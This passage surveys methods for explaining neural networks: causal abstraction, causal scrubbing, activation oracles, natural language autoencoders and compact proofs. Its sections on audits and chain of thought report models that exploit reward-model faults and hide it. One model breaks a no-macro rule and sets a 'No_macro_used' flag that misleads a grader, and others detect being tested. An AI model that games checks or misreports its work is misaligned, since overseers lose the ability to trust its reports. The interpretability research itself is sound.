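DAS reached an IIA of 100% on a puzzle that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning. The network takes four objects as input and must output whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two (both pairs equal, or both unequal). The algorithm matched to the network tests each pair for equality and then compares the results.

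DAS also reached 100% in a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differed by a single word. The algorithm had a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But closer study showed that the matching activations contained separate representations of the two words. At that point, the network had the information needed to compute the relation but had not yet computed it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues could not split up the equality variables in this way, so the algorithm with those variables is better supported, even though the scores are the same.

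### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced *causal scrubbing*. The researcher replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right, and checks how well the network still performs. This tests a prediction that the output will stay the same, whereas an interchange intervention usually tests a prediction that it will change.

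Suppose the hypothesis about the adding network is that G carries only the sum x + y, a second group carries only z, and all other activations are irrelevant. To test this on the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can take G's values from a run on (0, 3, 8), where x + y is also 3, and the second group's values from a run on (7, 7, 3), where z is also 3. Everything else can come from runs on random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output 6. If G instead stored y + z, the swap would replace 5 with 11 and the output would probably be wrong.

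Causal scrubbing uses interchange interventions, the same operation that DAS applies in a rotated space. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that these interventions are also called activation patching and resampling ablation. Causal scrubbing adds to the usual test of a circuit by also checking the parts inside it. The usual test disables everything outside the circuit, which shows whether the remaining parts are enough, but not whether they carry the information that the researcher attributes to them.

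A vague hypothesis can easily get a good score. If a researcher claims that every detail of every activation matters, then no two inputs count as equivalent, so nothing is replaced and the network performs as well as before. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses that permit about the same amount of replacement. An average score can also hide errors, because replacements that happen to improve the output on some inputs can offset damage on others.

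### The non-linear representation dilemma

The main objection to explanations of this form is that the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be as simple as the rotations DAS uses. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago, arguing that if any mapping from physical states to computational states will do, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Searle's example was a wall running a word processor. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps.

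Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof covers interventions that use values from actual inputs, and rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
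- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give every variable of the algorithm a place.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption if their numbers have unlimited precision. They concede that the third can fail in theory, but consider it realistic in practice.

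If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify which base and source inputs were involved in a swap. It can then look up the algorithm's output for that swap and set the activations so that the network gives the same output. Because the map supplies the algorithm's outputs, the match reveals almost nothing about the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a map can be found in practice, since a proof that it exists does not show this. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the equality puzzle, this non-linear map reached an IIA of over 80% even in networks with random weights. In trained networks, IIA with rotations fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the two equalities were no longer available there in a simple form, but the non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer.

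They then used indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues' name-completion task. The algorithm had one variable, the order of the names, and the networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The non-linear map reached 100% IIA in models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learn the task, although less accurately after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map achieved nearly perfect IIA throughout training. A rotation came close to perfect IIA only at the end of training. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it does not cover the models that had not learned it.

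### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and there is a good deal of evidence that they often do. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. However, Csordás and colleagues had found one in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, where a symbol's identity determines the direction of its representation and its position determines the length. Researchers who allow only rotations will miss variables like this, but those who allow more complex maps will find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be.

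A second reply is that the map should work on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, which is strong evidence that the map had memorised facts about particular names. The same map had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the usual held-out test would not have caught the problem. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that makes memorisation useless.

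Comparing results across maps and networks also helps. During training, the IIA of a rotation rose roughly as the Pythia model's own performance did, while that of the complex map was high throughout. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the rotation tracks something the model learned, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that a rotation's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a simple map may do part of the task itself.

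### Spurious matches with linear maps

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) later weakened the first reply by showing, in *Parasite Features*, that even linear maps can match a network to an algorithm it does not use. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

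Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The number direction is −0.5 for both because both nouns are singular, and a value above 0 makes the verb plural. The two sentences have the activations (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). If a researcher takes the diagonal between the two directions as the variable and swaps its value from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence, the activations become (0, 0.5) and the verb turns plural. The subject's gender appears to control the number of the verb, but this connection exists only in the map. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, and they prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

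They also found a plausible-looking case in a real model. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Rotations had failed to locate a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions succeeded. Swapping the variable changed the tens digit as expected from the algorithm. But deleting both dimensions only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after deleting two random dimensions. The model can apparently add without the variable. Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the test is not conclusive, but it is easy to run, and IIA alone would not have shown that the variable might be unnecessary.

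Researchers disagree about which matches count as spurious. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion that relied on a direction with no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions, so using one is not in itself a fault. *Parasite Features* argues that the fault is joining two directions that the model uses independently. This is a better criterion, but applying it requires knowing which directions are independent, and the paper offers no general definition of independence. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with the related risk that interventions produce activations unlike any that occur in normal use.

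More than one algorithm may match a network. Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) and found several different algorithms that matched the same small network perfectly.

### Deciding whether two networks share an algorithm

All these methods require someone to propose an algorithm, which is hard for a task as varied as predicting text. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. If they do, a researcher could study the smaller network and apply the findings to the larger one.

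They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the task. A network and its variants should share an algorithm. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If networks 1 and 2 share an algorithm, network 1 should be closer to its own variant than to network 2 only about half the time. If they don't, it should nearly always be closer to its own variant. With p as the share of comparisons in which a network is at least as close to its own variant, the score, called congruity, is

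congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

so it is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the congruity score on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, built a transformer for each, and generated 100 variants of each transformer. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. The score can also reflect degrees of similarity, since it averaged 0.43 between different procedures that all relied on sorting and only 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

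On indirect object identification, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. Earlier researchers had studied the circuits by hand and also found that each family consistently uses its own method. This pattern had exceptions, such as an unexplained resemblance between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium. The test also relied on those earlier studies to decide which parts were safe to alter, so it saved less work than it might seem.

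The paper proves upper and lower bounds that relate the difference between two algorithms to the difference between the networks' activations. The upper bound is weak when an algorithm is specified so loosely that very different networks count as implementing it. By the 2025 theorem, this problem is as severe as possible if all maps are allowed, so the comparison again depends on restricting the map.

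### Extracting a program

A researcher can also try to extract an algorithm from the network instead of proposing one. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, MIPS, a system built to turn small networks into Python programs without human help. The networks are recurrent, meaning they read a sequence one item at a time and update a list of activations, called the hidden state, after each item.

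MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly, and simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. It then records the hidden states on many inputs. On simple tasks these form tight clusters. A network that adds binary numbers, for example, has four, one for each combination of the output digit and the carried digit. In other networks the hidden states form a regular grid, which MIPS converts into whole numbers. If a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so each value is 0.2 plus 1.5 times a whole number (1, 2, 4 or 5). Once the states are discrete, the network's update rule becomes a table, and MIPS looks for the shortest formula that reproduces it. This produces a program whose variables already correspond to the network's activations.

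Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks involving lists of whole numbers, and it produced a fully accurate program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples to write a program from, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison dates from January 2024, and language models have since become much better at programming. The tasks also favoured MIPS, because the researchers had removed any that their networks failed to learn perfectly.

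The approach requires hidden states that fall into a manageable number of clusters or onto a grid. Later work has used code for narrower purposes in networks that process ordinary text. For example, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use Python rules for single weights.

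## Explanations written in ordinary language

People need training to read circuits, causal abstractions and extracted programs. Many researchers would rather have a sentence, such as "this neuron responds to pets" or "the model is about to rhyme with 'rabbit'". The class E of allowed explanations then consists of all texts up to a certain length. But an English sentence does not come with a prediction about activations, so researchers have to decide what it implies about them before they can test it.

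### Labels for neurons and features

The simplest explanation of this kind is a label for one neuron, or for one feature from a sparse autoencoder. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated both the writing and the scoring of labels, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and collect passages where the neuron is highly active.
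2. Show these passages to a language model and ask it to describe what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a language model the description alone, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some test passages.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. If aᵢ is the true activation on item i and cᵢ the predicted one, with means ā and c̄ and standard deviations s_a and s_c over n items, then

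score = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (s_a s_c)

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron outputs 1 for the first three and 0 for the rest, so the right label is "pet". The label "dog" predicts 1 for only the first and third pictures. The true activations have a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the predictions have a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The products of their deviations from these means average 1/6, so the correlation score for "dog" is (1/6) / (0.5 × 0.47) = 0.71.

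The table compares the correlation with three other scores. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, and precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
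| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

The label "animal" has perfect recall although it is too general, and "dog" and "cat" each have perfect precision although they are too specific. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the label predicts the same value for every picture.

The flaw in recall matters because a very common way to check a label measures only recall. In this check, researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them.

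### Which scores can be trusted

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by damaging correct labels. In one test they made each label too specific by randomly deleting half of its positive predictions. In the other they made it too general by adding about as many false positives as there were true positives. A reliable score should drop in both tests, and they required this for more than 90% of neurons. Only five scores clearly passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

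Correlation failed, however, on the kind of sample that Bills and colleagues had used to save work, which mixed a neuron's most activating inputs with random ones. When a label was made too general, the score dropped for only 60% of real neurons if half the sample came from each group, compared with 99.9% under ordinary random sampling. Most features are active on a tiny share of inputs, so a few random inputs seldom include one where an overgeneral label is wrong. Published scores based on such samples may therefore be too high for overgeneral labels.

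Even a perfect correlation shows only what activates a neuron. The questions in μ include no interventions, so a label can correctly describe the neuron's inputs without revealing its effect on later layers. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) address this by treating each neuron as a reason for or against a statement, such as "the image shows a 3", and calculating the reason's strength from the neuron's activations. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations the opposite way. For nine of the ten digits, the network changed its answer every time. Making it choose a particular digit was harder and worked about 60% of the time for most digits. However, the method can only test statements that researchers supply.

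### Models that answer questions about activations

A label covers one unit over many inputs. To find out what a whole list of activations represents at one moment, researchers have trained language models to take activations as input alongside words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, call such a model an activation oracle. It starts as a copy of the network under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the researchers add the activations they want to ask about, v, to the oracle's own activations h at a placeholder:

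h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions an assistant had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. Researchers can generate unlimited examples of this last kind from any text.

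An oracle could do well by *text inversion*, reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering from that. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used tests in which the text did not contain the answer. One test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. They also trained models on facts about 100 invented people and prompted them with only a name. Oracles for the open models answered questions about these people correctly about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

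The oracles beat every earlier interpretability method at uncovering secrets, but on one of the study's three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's inputs and outputs did better. The oracles were wrong most of the time about the secret words and the invented people. They had no training in expressing uncertainty, so they often answered when they had little evidence.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of this to the training questions, many of which were hard to answer from the activations and so rewarded guessing. They instead had another language model split written reasoning in two and ask about the second half. The questions had to be hard to answer from the words of the first half, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together with other changes, such as supplying activations from five layers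 instead of one, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. One test in the benchmark uses activations from identical words that followed different earlier text, so an oracle that only recovered those words would give the same answer each time.

Bauer and colleagues still call the gain in capability marginal. When they trained oracles for narrow tasks, the oracles matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them. In an early comparison, a model that received the text instead of the activations also did about as well as the oracle. They don't regard this as strong evidence, but if the result held, using an oracle to monitor a model would be no better than reading the text. An oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains a particular piece of information.

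### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

Activation oracles learn mainly from questions with known answers, but nobody knows the right answers for most of what a network represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for them by training two copies of a model together. A verbaliser, V, writes a description of an activation list h. A reconstructor, R, sees only that description and tries to reproduce h. Training minimises

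L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean of h over many texts. For example, if guessing the mean every time gives an error of 1 and the trained pair has an error of 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

L does not require the description to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

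Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can also edit a description and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, and reconstructed activations from both versions. When they added the difference to the model's activations strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. They reported a success rate of only about 50%, and some of the lines were odd. This is still better evidence for a description than a good reconstruction, because it links the description to what the model does next.

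The method also helped in a simulated audit. The researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known faults in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent that could read the descriptions could find this underlying cause of the model's quirks without access to the training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already reflected the documents that had taught the model about those faults. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks the agent found.

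### Detecting invented claims

Some of the claims that oracles and verbalisers produce are made up. Readers can check claims about the input text against the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this using text similar to language models' training data. They found that a substantial share of the claims were false and that this share did not fall during training. For instance, one description of a passage on Korean historical records included the name of a source that the passage did not mention.

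Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims that gave names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

Bauer and colleagues suggest asking an oracle the same question repeatedly. When naming a secret word, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases were kept.

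These checks need a known answer, which claims about a network's internal state usually lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was treating a situation as a test. They reasoned that such descriptions, if accurate, should become more or less common as the situation became more or less test-like. The descriptions did mention testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often, or no more often, when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. Artificially strengthening or weakening the model's representation of being tested also had the expected effect. These results support comparisons between conditions, but the rate of such descriptions is not the probability that the model regards a given situation as a test.

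### Which internal content can be put into words

A verbaliser is a separate model, so its descriptions may include things that the original model could not report. To find out what a model itself can report, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how activations make it more likely to produce particular words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one matrix per layer:

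J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how a slight change in the activations at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer's activations at token t′, which is the same token or a later one. The average covers positions in 1,000 texts, so it captures a general tendency to produce a word rather than the use of that word in one context. Multiplying a list of activations by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

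For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

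Gurnee and colleagues then asked how much of a network's activity is available for report in this way. They use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer. In one experiment, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers split each concept's representation into its J-space part, which accounted for about 7% of the variance, and the remainder. The model's answers depended mostly on the J-space part. When the researchers replaced it with that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

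Other tasks hardly depend on that part. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in both cases, so someone reading the lens could easily have concluded that the model was using it in both. In another task, the model broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. Numbers appeared only when the question required the model to know the line's length.

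An account built from what a model can report will therefore leave out much of its routine processing. A trained decoder may capture more, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reconstructed most of the variance in activations from their decoder's descriptions. However, the two figures come from different models and methods, and reconstructing an activation doesn't necessarily identify the part that a task depends on. The lens may also miss content that the model could report, because it only covers concepts that fit in a single token and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

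The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison with that theory in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The findings about reportable content do not depend on the comparison.

### Chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is part of the model's output, so it needs explaining too, even though it reads like an explanation. It can also help cause the answer, because the model takes its own earlier words as input. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on mathematical problems when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written steps apparently replaced some of the intermediate results the model would otherwise have held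 internally.

A model's written reasoning can contribute to its answer and still be an incomplete or inaccurate record of how it got there. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (reusable pieces of code) in a task. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The verbaliser's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no such reasoning in anything the model wrote. They also compared descriptions with written output in 16 evaluations. In ten of these, the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote anything suggesting this.

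A model's answer can contradict its written reasoning. Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated repeatedly that the answer to a problem was 24 and still gave 48. Explanations that a model gives afterwards are no more reliable. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, although their graph showed separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum.

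Written reasoning is still useful evidence. In an evaluation that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the reasoning showed that the model suspected a test more often than the verbaliser did, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Bauer and colleagues found that in many settings, reading the chain of thought gives the same insight as questioning an oracle. The chain of thought is a good place to look first, but if it mentions no hidden aim, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

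### Plausible sentences that miss the computation

The main objection to explaining a network in text is that a sentence can sound right and still miss what the network computes. The sentence may be false, as with the invented Korean source. The Spanish passage is more troubling, because the readout was correct but the task did not depend on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbaliser might infer things the activation does not contain. Even an accurate description gives only the contents of one layer at one token, not how the network computed them or what it does with them next, so it is not causal-mechanistic by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions.

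Some information may also be impossible to describe in words. For example, a network can have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and may be unable to generate a description of the trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it.

Defenders of text reply that an explanation is of little use if hardly anyone can read it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this case against sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, whose outputs "don't speak for themselves". People can read a description directly, and software can search and sort thousands of them. Such descriptions helped researchers when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the text suggested it, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English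 but left the answers in Russian. They looked for such data and found it. An oracle would have been less helpful, because nobody would have known to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

I find the reply convincing for generating hypotheses, but it does not answer the objection.

 

A hypothesis based on a description still needs to be tested by other methods. For example, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 outweighed the feature for the calculator's result.

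Explanations in text also take a lot of compute to produce at scale. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so it is impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Probes and sparse autoencoders use little enough compute that developers might run them on far more of a model's activity.

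## Proofs about a network's behaviour

A valid proof guarantees that its conclusion about a network is true, which a fluent description cannot do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a network's mechanism to prove that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. A better explanation should make such a proof shorter or raise the share it guarantees.

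Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a particular calculation, run on the weights of any network with the same design, never gives a result above that network's true accuracy. The other is the record of running the calculation on the network in question. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. If the explanation behind the calculation is wrong, the guarantee is weaker but still true.

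In the earlier scheme, the class E contains proofs that accuracy is at least b, and the error D is the gap between b and the true accuracy. Shorter proofs are also better, but D does not measure length. Two proofs require no explanation of the network. The trivial proof shows that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work because it is true of any network. The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but amounts to collecting the computational trace for each input.

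### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had a single attention head and no neurons. On average, they gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison.

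The head gives larger numbers higher scores and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.236. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so an increase of 1 multiplies the number's weight by e^1.236, or about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 50, 20, 48, the number 50 therefore gets about 12 times the weight of 48 and about 92% of the total, so the output is mostly a copy of 50.

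The order of the numbers and the route by which information bypasses the head have little effect. The head copies numbers below about 7 unreliably, but this matters only when all four numbers in a sequence are that small, as in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

The first shortcut removes most sequences from the check. In the sequence 50, 20, 10, 48, the last number needs separate treatment because the model answers from that position. Because the head outputs a weighted average, whether the model prefers a particular wrong answer to 50 depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number. Let P be the sum of the terms for 50 and 48, and let A and B be the terms for 20 and 10. If order has no effect, the model prefers 50 to that wrong answer when P + A + B is negative.

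If the model is right on 50, 20, 20, 48 and on 50, 10, 10, 48, then P + 2A and P + 2B are both negative. Adding them and halving the result shows that P + A + B is also negative, so the original sequence doesn't need to be checked. The proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the least favourable order each time. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values (here 64) instead of the fourth power, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It guarantees 95.3% accuracy with about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

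The saving in computation is much larger for longer sequences. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than it takes to train any existing language model. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

A proof that takes less computation has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. One method is to group all numbers well below the largest. If the largest is 50, the proof might cover everything up to 40 in one step. In that group, 40 may receive the most attention while 12 does the most to raise the score of a wrong answer. The proof has to allow for an imaginary number that does both. It also counts sequences with another number between 40 and 50 as mistakes.

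Choosing the worst case for each part of a network separately can greatly weaken the accuracy guarantee. Suppose two parts contribute 10 and −9 to the right answer's lead on some inputs, and −10 and 11 on the rest. The total is always 1, but adding each part's minimum gives −10 − 9 = −19. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the variation that both parts share into one of them before taking the minima. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

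The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | almost none | 0% |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Numbers grouped, worst cases separate | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |
| Numbers grouped, shared variation combined | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Attention scores also simplified | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |
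| Simplified scores, with a cheaper error bound | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

For large enough networks, the last two proofs verify the attention scores with less computation. They save little or no computation here because Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for verifying the copying.

### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

Every shortcut in a proof replaces part of the network with something simpler and leaves an error term. Researchers testing a circuit often set the unexplained parts to their average values, but a proof has to use worst-case values.

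The attention scores, for example, form a 64-by-64 table, which the network computes by multiplying four matrices. Nearly all of the table follows one pattern, in which larger numbers score higher whatever the last number is. A short proof uses this pattern and bounds the remainder, without multiplying out the matrices.

In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the leftover part never changes the difference between two scores in a row by more than 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score, so the leftover part is harmless. But finding the figure of 1.85 requires the full multiplication. The cheaper methods give much larger bounds:

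| Method | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and read off the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply out, then find the most the result can stretch any input | 10.7 |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch an input, then multiply | 43 |
| Find the overall size of each matrix, then multiply | 2,732 |

The third method assumes that the direction each matrix stretches most is also the direction the next matrix stretches most. In the real network these directions mostly don't line up, but the proof contains no explanation of the mismatch. The last bound is useless because the scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440. Gross and colleagues found a better method, based on differences within rows, that gave a bound of 5.67. Applying it to the whole chain of matrices took less computation but gave a bound of 97, and proofs of that kind guarantee only about 30% accuracy.

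Errors also build up from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general form,

ε_ℓ ≤ K_ℓ ε_(ℓ−1) + δ_ℓ

where ε_ℓ is the largest possible error after layer ℓ, K_ℓ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ_ℓ is the new error from simplifying that layer. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten. The actual errors might largely cancel, but the bound can't take this into account unless someone proves it.

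### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Brute force gives the best bound and requires no understanding, so an explanation has to be judged by how high a bound it gives for a given amount of computation, not by the bound alone. Every operation that a proof skips depends on a fact about the network, such as that order hardly matters, and the bound falls if that fact is not nearly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, and works on any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

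Gross and colleagues checked this link in two ways. First, they took the facts that a proof relies on as given and counted how many more numbers someone would have to look up to describe the model's behaviour. The count is about 2³⁰ for brute force, one for each possible answer to each input. It falls to about 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the shorter ones. Second, they compared models under the same type of proof and found that the bound was higher for models whose attention scores followed the single pattern more closely. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

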